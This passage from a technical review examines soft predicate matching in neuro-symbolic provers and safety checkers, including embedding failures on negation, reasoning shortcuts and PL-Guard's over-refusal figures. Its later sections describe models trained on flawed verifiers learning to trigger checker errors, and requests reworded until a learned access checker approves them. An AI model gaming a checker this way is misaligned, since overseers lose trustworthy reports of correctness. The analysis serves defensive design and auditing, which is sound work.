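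Weber and colleagues' NLProlog is a partial exception. It uses one set of vectors for predicates in rules and goals and another for predicates in facts, because the same word can mean different things in the two places. For example, a query about "parent" may ask who someone's parent is or whose parent someone is. Matching `public` in a goal to `shared` in a fact can therefore score differently from matching `shared` in a goal to `public` in a fact. But the system will learn this difference only if the training examples depend on it.

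The score itself can also be directional. *PROMPT2BOX* (2026) describes a measure that multiplies the cosine of two statements' vectors by the difference in their sizes, so swapping the statements changes the score's sign. Oddly, a statement then implies itself to degree 0, because the difference in size is zero.

Language models also seem to be poor at telling which way a relation runs. *Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs* (2026) gave models the definitions of two words and asked for the relation between them, once in each order. For pairs in which one word is more general than the other, such as "animal" and "dog", models given no examples got both orders right only 22% of the time and just one order right another 39% of the time. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) trained small classifiers on models' internal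 vectors to recognize such pairs, and accuracy fell by 24 to 29 percentage points when the pairs were reversed.

### Opposites and negations

A false match between `shared` and `public` is understandable because the two overlap. Matching `public` with `private`, or "may read" with "may not read", would be much worse, yet the usual way of learning vectors makes matches between opposites likely. As *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) explains, encoders learn a word's meaning from the words around it, and opposites appear in much the same surroundings. Most sentences about a public file, for example, would also make sense about a private one.

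*A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections* (Luisto, 2026) compared thousands of pairs of synonyms and antonyms using five sets of word vectors, including two from OpenAI's embedding models. Cosine similarity had much the same distribution for synonyms as for antonyms. The vectors did contain the difference, though. A small neural network given the vectors from OpenAI's larger model distinguished synonyms from antonyms with 85% accuracy, even on words it had not seen in training. A linear classifier reached only 52%, so the difference does not lie along one simple direction.

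For predicates that are whole phrases, as in NLProlog, negation is the greater worry. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) tested eight leading embedding models on pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. A program negated the first sentence of each pair, and the study checked whether each model placed the original sentence closer to its negation or to the other sentence in the pair.

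One example was "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". A model called gte-base gave it a similarity of 0.82 with a close paraphrase and 0.94 with its negation. Over the whole dataset, the result depended on how good the paraphrase was:

| Human rating of the pair, from 0 to 1 | How often the negation was closer than the partner |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 99% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 52% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 23% |

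The first row is expected, because those partners are about something else. The last row is the one that matters for a prover, because the negation scored higher almost a quarter of the time even against a sentence that people judged nearly equivalent.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a guard in software that people already use. The guard is meant to detect when a rewritten instruction no longer says the same thing, and it raises an alarm if the cosine falls below 0.60. In the test, it passed all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, as well as all 15 faithful ones. One of the 56 changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness, and scored 0.96. Moving the threshold would hardly have helped, because the altered instructions scored between 0.83 and 1.00 and the faithful ones between 0.87 and 0.99.

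Frias shows that embeddings can represent negation to some extent. Reversing an instruction usually changes only a word or two, while a faithful paraphrase may change nearly every word, so comparing the two mixes up meaning with wording. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best encoders scored a random paraphrase above a random reversal 79% to 90% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Each task had only ten pairs of each kind, and one person labelled them all. Word overlap isn't matched in real records, so a prover has to work with the harder, unmatched comparisons.

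*MOLDCAST* (Banerjee and Usbeck, 2026) reports a result more favorable to similarity, though its aim was to find contradictions. Its test uses Wikipedia edits that changed a fact, most often a number. Banerjee and Usbeck translated each sentence into German and back to get a paraphrase, then compared the paraphrase with the original sentence and with the edited one. Cosine similarity ranked the contradicting sentence first in only 1.2% of 3,932 cases. This is a failure at finding contradictions, but a prover needs the agreeing sentence, which cosine similarity ranked first nearly every time.

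A prover with a threshold accepts any match that scores above it, so it can accept a contradiction even when an agreeing sentence scores higher. The contradictions still ranked close to the top of a collection of 41,888 sentences. They averaged 0.535 on the ranking measure, where second place every time would earn 0.63. A threshold low enough to admit ordinary paraphrases could easily admit them too. The agreeing sentence may also be missing from the records. The only record about who can see f3 is `shared(f3)`, so `public(f3)` has no better match.

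*ExecRetrieval* (2026) tested newer models on computer code. For each programming query, it measured the query's similarity to a correct program and to several versions with a deliberate bug. At least one buggy version scored higher than the correct one in 67% of queries with Gemini Embedding 2 and 78% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. These figures are less bad than they sound, because random scoring would rank at least one of two buggy versions above the correct one two-thirds of the time. The typical gap was 0.002, which suggests that the bugs barely change the scores, rather than that they consistently raise them.

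### Can training repair the score?

If the vectors contain the information, one can try to make the score reflect it. Cao did this by giving more weight to the dimensions that respond to negation. On a harder test, where a model must pick the true paraphrase from three sentences containing negations and opposites, the eight models averaged 59% without the weighting and 74% with weights learned from only 200 examples. A larger model built on Qwen2 improved from 82% to 87%.

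A more thorough approach is to retrain the encoder on pairs of texts that look alike but differ in meaning. In *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026) retrained four encoders on negations, swapped roles ("the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog") and reversed spatial relations. Retraining separated some of these pairs but made every encoder worse at ordinary search, by 8–9% for three of them and 40% for the fourth. Ralev and colleagues argue that keeping related texts together conflicts with keeping near-identical texts with different meanings apart, and that a single vector has to do both. They had more success with a small second network that compares two sentences word by word.

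Worse search would matter less in an access checker, which has only a few dozen predicates and doesn't have to find documents on every subject. Its designers could list the pairs that must not match and train the model not to match them. The Neural Theorem Prover's usual training includes no such pairs.

### Entailment models

Entailment models try to determine directly whether one statement implies another. They take a premise and a hypothesis, in that order, and label the pair as implication, contradiction, or neither. Given "f3 is shared" and "f3 is public", such a model can accept the implication in one direction and reject it in the other. Its input can also include a sentence explaining what "shared" means in this company, which a fixed vector for the word cannot take into account.

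These models still make many mistakes. On MNLI, a standard collection of English sentence pairs, *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) reports an accuracy of 86.7% for the larger BERT model from 2018 and 90.2% for its successor RoBERTa, so the better one is wrong about one time in ten. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) tested two small current language models on 315 items in Hebrew. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was wrong on 20% and GPT-5.4 mini on 26%, though larger models probably do better. Two human annotators disagreed with the official answers on 17% and 11% of the items, which suggests that some of those answers are debatable.

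Overall accuracy also doesn't show what a model relies on. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, used the Levy/Holt dataset, which comes very close to what a prover needs. Each item has two statements about the same pair of named things, with one predicate in each, and the task is to decide whether the first implies the second.

Cheng and colleagues noticed that when the implication holds, the second predicate is usually the more common word. There is a good reason for this. Implication often runs from the specific to the general, as from "whisper" to "talk", and general words are more common. A model can therefore do well by comparing how common the words are. To test for this, they split the dataset into items where the shortcut gives the right answer and items where it gives the wrong one. The scores are areas under a curve,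 and higher is better:

| Model | Shortcut right | Shortcut wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 84.3 | 70.6 |
| Llama 3 70B, trained on entailment | 85.3 | 69.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.3 | 57.2 |
| Mistral 7B, trained on entailment | 83.6 | 58.8 |

Training on entailment improved Mistral a great deal where the shortcut works and hardly at all where it fails, so most of what it learned seems to have been the shortcut. These are older open models, and the newest ones may rely on it less. But the shortcut could cause errors in the access checker. "Public" is a more common English word than "shared", so the shortcut favours the inference from `shared` to `public`, which is the wrong direction.

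Frias tried replacing the cosine guard with an entailment model. The model scored 0.83 at telling faithful rewrites from altered ones on the first set of instructions, where 0.5 is guessing, but only 0.53 on a second set written separately. The second set had only 40 items, so the true figure could be from 0.36 to 0.71, but the drop suggests that such a model should not be tested only on examples its designers wrote.

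An entailment model estimates whether one statement follows from another, which is what substituting one predicate for another requires. It is wrong perhaps one time in ten on material like its training data, and more often on other material. Using one would make the matching assumptions in a proof more reliable, but not certain.

### What soft matching gains, and how NLProlog gained it

Imperfect matches can still be worth having, because they connect phrases such as "is located in" and "lies in". NLProlog is the best early evidence of how much there is to recover. It equalled or beat the neural question-answering systems that Weber and colleagues compared it with on all five sets of development questions:

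| Questions about | Best rival (%) | NLProlog (%) | Without rule templates (%) | Without the trained entity layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interactions (MedHop) | 52.63 | 65.78 | 64.33 | 37.13 |
| Publishers | 75.93 | 83.33 | 83.33 | 68.52 |
| Developers | 68.97 | 68.97 | 68.97 | 41.38 |
| Countries | 66.49 | 77.84 | 74.23 | 72.16 |
| Record labels | 78.09 | 79.51 | 74.91 | 64.66 |

Some of these sets are tiny, with only 29 questions about developers and 54 about publishers. On the hidden MedHop test, one of the two rival systems scored 18.5 points higher than NLProlog. Still, the gains are real, and they come from true conclusions that exact matching would have missed.

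The last two columns show that the gains came more from the layer that adjusts the entity vectors than from the rule templates. Removing the templates made no difference on two sets and lowered the score by at most 4.6 points on the others. Removing the layer lowered the score more on every set, so the pattern already seen for drug interactions also appears in other tasks.

Weber and colleagues also examined 55 questions about publishers, developers, countries and record labels that NLProlog got wrong and a rival system got right. In 49% of them, NLProlog matched the wrong entities, often by relying on a rule of thumb, such as choosing a record label from the artist's country. In 22%, it found the right entities in a sentence that did not express the relation the question asked about. In another 25%, its answer was correct but the dataset listed a different one. Excluding that 25%, about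 two-thirds of the errors came from mismatched entities and most of the rest from mismatched predicates.

This sample can't be used to estimate how often NLProlog's matches are wrong in general, because it excludes every question that the competing systems also got wrong and every right answer that depended on a bad match. The proof that places a concert hall in Russia by matching the hall with Saint Petersburg would count as a success because its answer is right.

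### Reasoning shortcuts

That proof could arise because training rewarded NLProlog for correct answers, not for correct matches, so any set of vectors that produced those answers was sufficient. In systems where a neural network decides which predicates hold, the same problem leads to reasoning shortcuts, as in the networks that swapped two digits. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) credits Marconato and colleagues (2023) with describing the unintended meanings that result.

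Two predicates are enough to see how it happens. Suppose a network reads a file's description and decides whether the file is `public` and whether it is `scanned` for malware. The checker now requires both:

`permitted(J) :- reads(J,F), public(F), scanned(F).`

The training data contain only the correct decisions, with no labels for the two predicates. Compare a network that learns the intended meanings with one that swaps them:

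| File | Correct decision | Intended network: public, scanned | Swapped network: public, scanned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public and scanned | permit | yes, yes | yes, yes |
| Public, not scanned | refuse | yes, no | no, yes |
| Scanned, not public | refuse | no, yes | yes, no |
| Neither | refuse | no, no | no, no |

Both networks make every decision correctly and obey the rule, so more data of this kind cannot distinguish them. A network must answer "yes, yes" for the first kind of file, but it can give any of the three remaining answers for each of the other three kinds. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to get every decision right, of which one is intended and the rest are shortcuts.

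The mistake does no harm until someone uses a predicate in a new rule. Suppose the company starts publishing a list of its public files:

`list_externally(F) :- public(F).`

The swapped network will list private files that have passed a malware scan. Every symbol in the proof matches exactly, and an auditor who reads `public(f3)` will find nothing wrong with it.

Some rules constrain a network even less. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) points out that a network can satisfy "if P then Q" by always predicting that P is false. For example, a network that never classifies a file as public satisfies the rule that every public file is shared, whatever it has learned about sharing.

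More varied rules are one remedy. If the training data also include correct decisions about the external list, only 4 of the 27 possibilities remain. All 4 get `public` right, but they can still be wrong about whether a private file has been scanned. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, which are ways of exchanging concepts that leave every rule satisfied. Swapping `public` and `scanned` is one such symmetry, and the rule for the external list breaks it. But symmetries are easy to miss. The same paper constructs a case in which the rules meet a condition for telling the concepts apart, yet a shortcut survives because several concepts can exchange meanings in a longer cycle.

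Labelling some of the predicates directly is often more effective. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) classifies each input by its closeness to labelled examples and needs only one example per concept. The paper reports F1 scores, which combine how many of a concept's cases a system finds with how many of its claims are correct. The score for the concepts rose from 4% with standard DeepProbLog to 96% on a handwritten digit task, and from 25% to 94% on a geometric pattern task. The method works best when inputs that share a concept form clusters in the vector space, as images of the same digit tend to do. File descriptions may cluster less clearly, so the checker would also need labels for the cases where the shortcuts differ, such as private files that have passed a scan.

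## How can a false conclusion pass the score threshold?

Some wrong pairs of predicates score as high as right ones or higher, so any threshold low enough to be useful lets some false matches through. How often this happens depends on more than the threshold, because a prover compares many pairs and reports the best result, training raises the scores of proofs that worked before, and anyone who wants approval can reword a request until it passes.

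### Where thresholds come from

Weber and colleagues set NLProlog's threshold to 0.5, which is the score their rescaled cosine gives two vectors at right angles. Unrelated vectors tend to score close to this, because almost any two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly at right angles. In 300 dimensions, about 95% of random pairs score between 0.44 and 0.56, and half score above 0.5, so the threshold would accept half of all matches even if the vectors contained no information. Trained vectors do contain information, but 0.5 is still a very low threshold.

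Other systems are stricter. Arabshahi, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Conversational Neuro-Symbolic Commonsense Reasoning*, describe CORGI, a prover that works out the unstated conditions in everyday commands. It matches the arguments of two atoms only if their cosine, without rescaling, is above 0.9. Chanin and Hunter (2023), in *Neuro-symbolic Commonsense Social Reasoning*, match descriptions of social situations with rules of thumb. They tune the threshold by hand and find that values near 0.9 work well, but on the rescaled cosine. Converting each threshold to the widest angle it accepts makes them easier to compare:

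| System | Threshold | Score | Widest angle accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLProlog | 0.5 | rescaled cosine | 90° |
| Chanin and Hunter, typical value | 0.9 | rescaled cosine | 37° |
| Chanin and Hunter, one experiment | 0.925 | rescaled cosine | 32° |
| CORGI | 0.9 | plain cosine | 26° |

Even the angles are only roughly comparable, because the systems get their vectors from different models.

Of the three, only Chanin and Hunter report how errors change with the threshold. Raising it made the accepted matches more reliable but rejected more of the true ones. To test for false matches, they paired each situation with a randomly chosen rule, such as a situation about befriending an ex's sister with a rule about birthday presents. These pairs are easy to reject, so a threshold that works on them may still accept near misses like `shared` and `public`. Chanin and Hunter also name opposites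 as a weakness.

CORGI's user study provides even less evidence about false matches, because the study counted a task as successful whenever the system completed a proof. CORGI applies its threshold only to arguments. A separate network chooses which rules to try, and CORGI does not then test the predicates for similarity. Checking a random sample of a system's own matches would give a better basis for setting a threshold, though someone has to label the sample.

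### Many candidates and one winner

Suppose a wrong match passes the threshold with probability q. N independent wrong matches all fail with probability (1 − q)^N, so

P(at least one wrong match passes) = 1 − (1 − q)^N

Suppose each wrong candidate has a probability q of passing the threshold, independently of the others. If q is 0.001 and the prover tries 1,000 wrong candidates, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. To bring that chance down to 1%, q would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

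The prover also reports the best match, whose score is a poor guide to how wrong matches usually score. Suppose wrong matches' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A threshold of 0.81 then lets through about one wrong match in 1,000.

| Wrong candidates | Chance that at least one passes | Average score of the best one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.65 |
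| 100 | 10% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.89 |

With 1,000 candidates, the best wrong match typically outscores the 0.80 between `public` and `shared`, although nothing about the vectors has changed.

Real candidates are not independent, because all records that use the word `shared` pass or fail together when the prover compares that word with `public`. The average number of wrong matches is still N × q, but they come in groups, so a given request is less likely to have any.

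Counting combinations of matches can also mislead, because combinations that share a match are not independent. A two-condition rule with 1,000 records has a million combinations. If both matches in a combination are wrong, both pass with a probability of one in a million, so the formula again gives a 63% chance that at least one combination passes. But if the prover can match the two conditions separately, a wrong proof needs at least one passing match for each condition, and the chance of that is 0.63 × 0.63, or about 40%.

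When a correct proof exists, it often scores higher than the wrong ones. The tests of the Neural Theorem Prover and NLProlog always included a correct answer among the candidates. An access checker also receives requests that it should refuse, which have no correct proof. For these requests, the checker compares the highest-scoring wrong proof with the threshold.

NLProlog's pruning doesn't help keep false conclusions from passing the threshold, because it removes only proofs that would not have scored highest. The top-scoring proof is the same as in a full search, even if its conclusion is false.

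Limiting proof depth reduces the number of candidate proofs. If each step offers ten choices, there are 1,000 possible proofs with three steps and 100,000 with five. But a limit also excludes longer true proofs, which adds to the bias towards short proofs that multiplying scores already creates.

CORGI limits the search differently, by trying only the five highest-ranked of its 228 rules and facts at each step. If those five were chosen at random and q were 0.001, the chance of accepting a wrong one would fall from 20% to 0.5%. The real benefit is smaller because the network selects the rules that look most suitable, and a wrong rule that looks suitable is also more likely to pass the threshold. If the ranking and the threshold used the same score, there would be no benefit.

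### How training strengthens a wrong proof

Thousands of times during training, the Neural Theorem Prover selects the highest-scoring proof of a true fact and improves only that proof's weakest match. If the selected proof reached the fact through bad reasoning, training still improves it as much as it would a good proof, while a good proof that scored lower gets no improvement.

Michiel de Jong and Fei Sha tested the effect of this in *Neural Theorem Provers Do Not Learn Rules Without Exploration*. One of their examples is the rule that anyone who has a brother has a sibling. Given that Emily has a brother, the prover can show that she has a sibling either by learning and applying the rule or by matching `HasBrother` directly with `HasSibling`. If the random starting vectors give the direct match a higher score, training strengthens that match and the prover doesn't learn the rule.

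Matching "brother" directly to "sibling" gives the right answer here, but the distance between them is the same in both directions, so the prover could also infer that someone's sibling is their brother. Training can correct this only if it includes facts labeled as false that expose the mistake.

To measure how often training finds the rule, de Jong and Sha generated artificial data with five predicates and one hidden rule. They gave the prover three blank rules of the right form to fill in, and ran each test 50 times:

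| Conditions in the hidden rule | Type of predicate | Prover recovered the rule | True facts outscored false ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | property | 48% | 91% |
| 1 | relation | 58% | 98% |
| 2 | property | 4% | 81% |
| 2 | relation | 2% | 89% |
| 3 | property | 2% | 81% |

The prover almost never found a rule with two or three conditions, but it still ranked true facts above false ones most of the time. Someone who tested only its conclusions would think it had learned much more than it had.

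Even with four times as many constants in the data, the prover still recovered only 2% of two-condition rules. The starting vectors mattered far more. When de Jong and Sha took the blank rule closest to the hidden one and halved the distance between them before training, recovery rose from 42% to 100% for one-condition rules and from 0% to 90% for two-condition rules. They also found a correlation of −0.85 between the final scores of the rule and the direct match, as one would expect if the two compete.

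The remedy was to update several proofs at once, including the best proof of each type. Recovery of two-condition rules rose to 92%, and recovery of three-condition rules reached 64%. This suggests that much of the problem came from how the prover learned, not from soft matching itself. However, recovery was only 47% when there were two hidden rules of two conditions each.

### Models trained to satisfy a checker

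Similar pressure arises when a separate model is trained on a checker's verdicts. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model generates answers and a fixed automatic checker accepts or rejects them. Training then adapts the model to the checker by making accepted answers more likely.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out when training can make a checker accept more answers while fewer are correct. Let p be the share of answers that the checker accepts, and w the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the checker never rejects a correct answer, the share of all answers that are correct is p(1 − w). Training pushes p up but does not directly control w. If p rises from 0.60 to 0.80 while w rises from 0.50 to 0.70, correct answers fall from 30% to 24%.

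In the simulations, the outcome depended heavily on what share of accepted answers was wrong at the start. At 10%, correctness improved along with acceptance. At 30%, correctness improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout.

Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model to rewrite strings of digits, using a checker that examined only the last two digits. By the end of training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. This shows how far the acceptance rate can exceed accuracy, although the experiment was designed to make such a result likely, since they had first taught the model to make errors that the checker would miss.

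Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of checker errors and conclude that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. In one study, reversing the checker's verdicts on a random 40% of questions lowered a model's final score on a maths test only from 76% to 72%. In another, the checker had a repeatable error that the model could learn to trigger, and accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. A third study used a learned scorer of reasoning steps as the reward, and accuracy on school maths problems fell from 71% to 31%. The evidence is narrow because almost all the training studies used Qwen models.

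Soft matching gives the same two words the same score every time, so its errors are repeatable. Repeatable errors are more dangerous than random ones whenever the model can choose the words that the checker compares.

A model does not always find the errors in the tests used to train it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compares two copies of a code-writing model trained on the same 250 tasks, one with ordinary tests that accept some wrong programs and one with stricter tests. The amount of wrong code that the ordinary tests rewarded stayed flat during training, and both copies improved.

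A formal checker can have the same problem if it checks less than its users want. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) trained a model to translate written requirements into temporal logic, which describes how a system may behave over time. The reward came from a checker that tested whether each formula was well formed, free of contradiction and not trivially true. After training, 86.2% of the formulas passed but only 27.8% had the same meaning as the requirement, so more than half of the formulas passed but were wrong.

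Yet this training helped. Without it, about 73% of formulas would have passed and only 18.2% were correct, so a rising pass rate is not by itself a bad sign.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model trained on feedback from Dafny, a program verifier, with partial credit for programs that compiled but failed verification. By the end of training, its average reward was 0.752 on training problems, but its reward on held-out problems had dropped to 0.539. The drop may be ordinary overfitting, but someone watching only the training reward would have missed it.

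Exact checking worked almost as well as training with the true answers in one comparison that Gupta and Joshi report. A model that learned from its own most common answers, using the proof checker Lean to select which of them to reward, averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when training used the true answers. Lean guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement, so someone still has to check that the statement expresses the original problem.

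### Requests reworded until they pass

A person or program that wants approval may be able to describe the same job or file in many ways. The formula for searching many candidates applies again, but N is now the number of attempts, which the proposer controls. If an unjustified request has a 1% chance of passing on each attempt, 69 independent attempts give it about an even chance of passing at least once.

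A proposer can also manipulate learned similarity deliberately, and may then need far fewer attempts to get a false conclusion accepted. The same problem can arise without bad intent, because a planning program that revises each rejected plan until the checker accepts one is also searching for a wording that passes.

Rewording achieves nothing when matching is exact and the proposer cannot edit the records. With soft matching, the defender has to keep measuring the checker's error rate, because it depends on who is making the requests. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% of those from stronger ones. They recommend measuring wrong acceptances and wrong rejections on a model's own outputs, at the start and end of training. An access checker needs the same measurements on current requests as well as on a test set from before it went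 into use.

The defender's choice of error rate also matters. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) defines the false-positive rate as the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests are unjustified, and the checker accepts 10 of them along with all 900 justified ones. Its false-positive rate is 10%, but only 10 of its 910 approvals, or 1.1%, are wrong. If 500 of the 1,000 requests are unjustified, the same checker gives 50 wrong approvals out of 550, or 9.1%, which makes each approval about eight times as likely to be wrong.

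A simpler measurement is the number of refusals before each approval for the same job and file. An approval on the first attempt deserves more trust than one on the fortieth.

### Signs of gaming

Gaming means changing a request to raise its score without making the conclusion any more true. The clearest sign is that the approval rate rises while audits find that the share of requests approved correctly stays flat. Suppose a checker approves 60% of requests in January, and an audit finds that 57% of all requests were approved correctly. In June it approves 75%, but the audit again finds 57%, so the whole increase comes from wrong approvals.

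Both figures have to be shares of all requests. If the audit reports only the share of approvals that are correct, a flat result is good news when approvals rise, because the number of correct approvals rises too.

The checker's logs cannot replace the audit. Moya and colleagues prove that if a record contains only the prompts, the answers and the checker's verdicts, no analysis of it can show whether all the accepted answers are correct, however much data it contains. But a partial audit can be enough to correct a model's training. When Moya and colleagues used audit results to adjust the training in the digit task, 95.2% of answers were correct with a quarter of the accepted answers audited, and 97.2% with all of them audited.

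Another sign is many scores just above the threshold and few just below it, counting only the last attempt at each request. Someone who rewords a request until it passes has no reason to continue afterwards, so the final score is often only slightly higher than necessary. Wrong matches from an ordinary search also tend to pass narrowly, but even more of them should fail narrowly. The defender has to keep the scores of refused requests too in order to see this difference.

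Scores can also cluster just above the threshold without anyone gaming the system. With the product rule and a threshold of 0.75, every request that matches `reads` with `opens` and `public` with `shared` scores 0.76. If 200 teams use those words, 200 scores will fall just above the threshold. Counting each combination of words only once removes this effect. Any cluster that remains is a good place to start an audit, but auditors still need a random sample of approvals to estimate the overall error rate.

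## What do safety checkers gain and lose with learned predicates?

Most of the recent safety checkers use a neural model to predict which predicates hold in a given case, a step known as predicate grounding. A program then applies fixed rules to these predictions, matching predicates exactly rather than by similarity. For example, *GuardAD* (2026) turns what a driving model perceives into predicates such as `Solid_Red_Light`, applies logical rules to them and revises unsafe actions.

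The access checker could work the same way. Suppose a language model reads f3's plain-text sharing settings and gives `public(f3)` a probability of 0.80. The rule then matches that atom symbol by symbol, so the proof contains no soft match. But the proof still relies on the unstated premise that f3 is public if the model classifies it as public. If the settings say "visible to everyone in the data team" and the model overlooks the last four words, job7 gets access as it did before.

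Grounding has one clear advantage over soft matching. The similarity of `shared` and `public` is the same number for every file, while a model that reads each file's settings can tell a file shared with one team from a file shared with everyone. But whoever writes the text the model reads can influence its answer.

### PL-Guard

*PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to chatbots. Its system checks a draft answer for two kinds of mistake, giving harmful help and refusing a harmless request. The system's policy consists of a set of rules and a list of predicates, each with a short description.

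The system gives a language model, Phi-3, the user's request, the draft answer and one predicate's description, and asks whether the predicate is true. It does not wait for a written reply. It takes the probabilities that the model assigns to "True" and "False" as the next word, and rescales them so that they add up to 1:

probability of the predicate = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))

If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.30 and "False" 0.20, with the rest spread over other words, the predicate gets 0.60.

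These numbers go into ProbLog as the probabilities of independent facts. Most of the work is then done by short rules that pair a property of the request with a property of the answer:

`unsafe_cyber_steps :- prompt_cyber_abuse, response_steps.`
`over_refusal_education :- prompt_benign_education, response_refuses.`

The system recommends refusing or rewriting if any rule about unsafe answers has a probability above 0.5. Otherwise, it recommends a helpful answer if a rule about needless refusals is above 0.5, and keeps the draft if none is. For example, Phi-3 refused when a user asked how to blow up a balloon. The system put the probability of a refusal at 0.867 and of a benign context at 0.621. Their product is about 0.54, which is above the threshold, so the system recommended answering.

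Chatterji and colleagues tested the system on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts, many of which sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones. Unsafe compliance is the share of unsafe prompts that got harmful guidance. Over-refusal is the share of safe prompts that got a refusal or a needlessly limited answer.

| Method | Unsafe compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 22.0% (44 of 200) | 2.0% (5 of 250) |
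| Policy placed in the prompt | 0.0% (0) | 33.2% (83) |
| Language model as judge | 6.0% (12) | 5.2% (13) |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% (1) | 14.4% (36) |

One failure in 200 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.8% at 95% confidence, which is still less than half the rate measured for the judge. PL-Guard gave 11 fewer harmful answers than the judge but 23 more needless refusals. A stricter judge might have produced the same tradeoff, but the experiment ran the judge at only one setting, so it is unclear what caused the improvement. Chatterji and colleagues wrote the policies by hand for XSTest, with help from GPT-5.5, so results may be worse on other prompts. Another language model, Qwen3.5, did the grading.

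The more convincing gain is that one can see where a decision went wrong, which a judge's one-word verdict would not show. In one failure, a user asked how to obtain another person's official record. The model gave the request a probability of only 0.060 of being harmful and the answer 0.107, so ProbLog computed 0.006 for unsafe compliance and the system kept the draft, which directed the user to the right government office. The arithmetic was correct, but the input probabilities did not reflect the privacy risk. Chatterji and colleagues suggest adding predicates for third-party records and for the user's authorization. They also think the benchmark's label is debatable, since sending someone to an official channel is arguably safe.

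They acknowledge that the True/False scores are not calibrated. Phi-3, a learned model, also writes the final answer after the rules run, and it may not follow their recommendation.

### Why PL-Guard acts on the strongest rule

PL-Guard's main policy has eight rules for unsafe answers. ProbLog can combine them into the probability that at least one applies, but the system ignores this number and looks only at the highest-scoring rule. The reason is that many weak scores add up. If each of eight independent rules has a probability of 0.1, the probability that at least one applies is 1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.57, which is above the threshold. Under a policy with a single broad rule at 0.1, the same answer would pass. A policy would become stricter simply because someone had written it in more detail. (The actual rules share conditions, so their probabilities would add up more slowly.)

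This is sensible if a score of 0.1 is mostly noise, but it would be a mistake if the scores were real probabilities. Eight independent rules scored 0.4 each would then give a 98% chance that at least one applies, and PL-Guard would still keep the answer.

Multiplying probabilities within a rule also makes the system more lenient. If the request and the answer each have a 0.70 probability of being harmful, the rule scores 0.49 and does not trigger. But multiplying assumes that the two are independent, and harmful answers mostly follow harmful requests. If they always did, the probability that both are harmful would be 0.70.

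### When "not proved" means "allowed"

When the proof score is low, the access checker cautiously denies the job access, but PL-Guard lets the answer through. This is because the two systems differ in what they have to prove before an action goes ahead.

The access checker could also be written the other way round:

`violation(J) :- reads(J,F), confidential(F).`
`allowed(J) :- \+ violation(J).`

The sign `\+` means "cannot be proved" (negation as failure), so a job is allowed unless the prover finds a violation. Suppose the file store holds the records `shared(f3)` and `restricted(f3)`, and the similarity is 0.80 between `restricted` and `confidential` and 0.95 between `opens` and `reads`. Job7 should not get access in this case, and the product rule gives `violation(job7)` a score of 0.76, the same score that `permitted(job7)` had under the original rule.

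| Threshold | Access only if permission is proved | Access unless a violation is proved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | permission proved, access granted (wrong) | violation proved, access refused (right) |
| 0.85 | permission not proved, access refused (right) | violation not proved, access granted (wrong) |
| Exact matching only | access refused (right) | access granted (wrong) |

Raising the match threshold helps a checker that proves actions are permitted, because it reduces false matches, which can prove a permission that does not exist. It harms a checker that looks for violations, because more matches are missed and a missed match can hide a real violation.

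The result in the last row is possible even though exact matching is sound, because soundness only guarantees that what the prover proves is true. The second checker acts on what the prover fails to prove, so it needs the prover to find every violation. An exact prover finds every violation that follows from its records and rules, but no record or rule connects `restricted` with `confidential`. Soft matching can supply that connection, which makes the checker safer here, and a false match only causes a needless refusal.

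Practices that lower scores, such as multiplying them, limiting the depth of proofs or keeping only the best proof, make both permissions and violations harder to prove. They are therefore cautious when a checker has to prove that an action is permitted, but not when it has to prove a violation. The cautious figure of 0.75 for `permitted(job7)` has no equivalent for violations, because a single proof gives no upper limit on the probability of its conclusion.

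Many policies mix the two directions. Suppose some jobs are exempt:

`violation(J) :- reads(J,F), confidential(F), \+ exempt(J).`

If the prover wrongly matches `audited(job7)` with `exempt(job7)`, it no longer finds a violation and job7 gets access. False matches are therefore the danger for `exempt`, while missed matches are the danger for `confidential` in the same rule. The number of `\+` signs between a predicate and the permission determines which error is dangerous. If the number is even (or zero), a false match can wrongly grant access, and if it is odd, a missed match can. With a single threshold for the whole program, guarding against one of these errors makes the other more likely, so a designer should set a high threshold for `exempt` and a low one for `confidential`.

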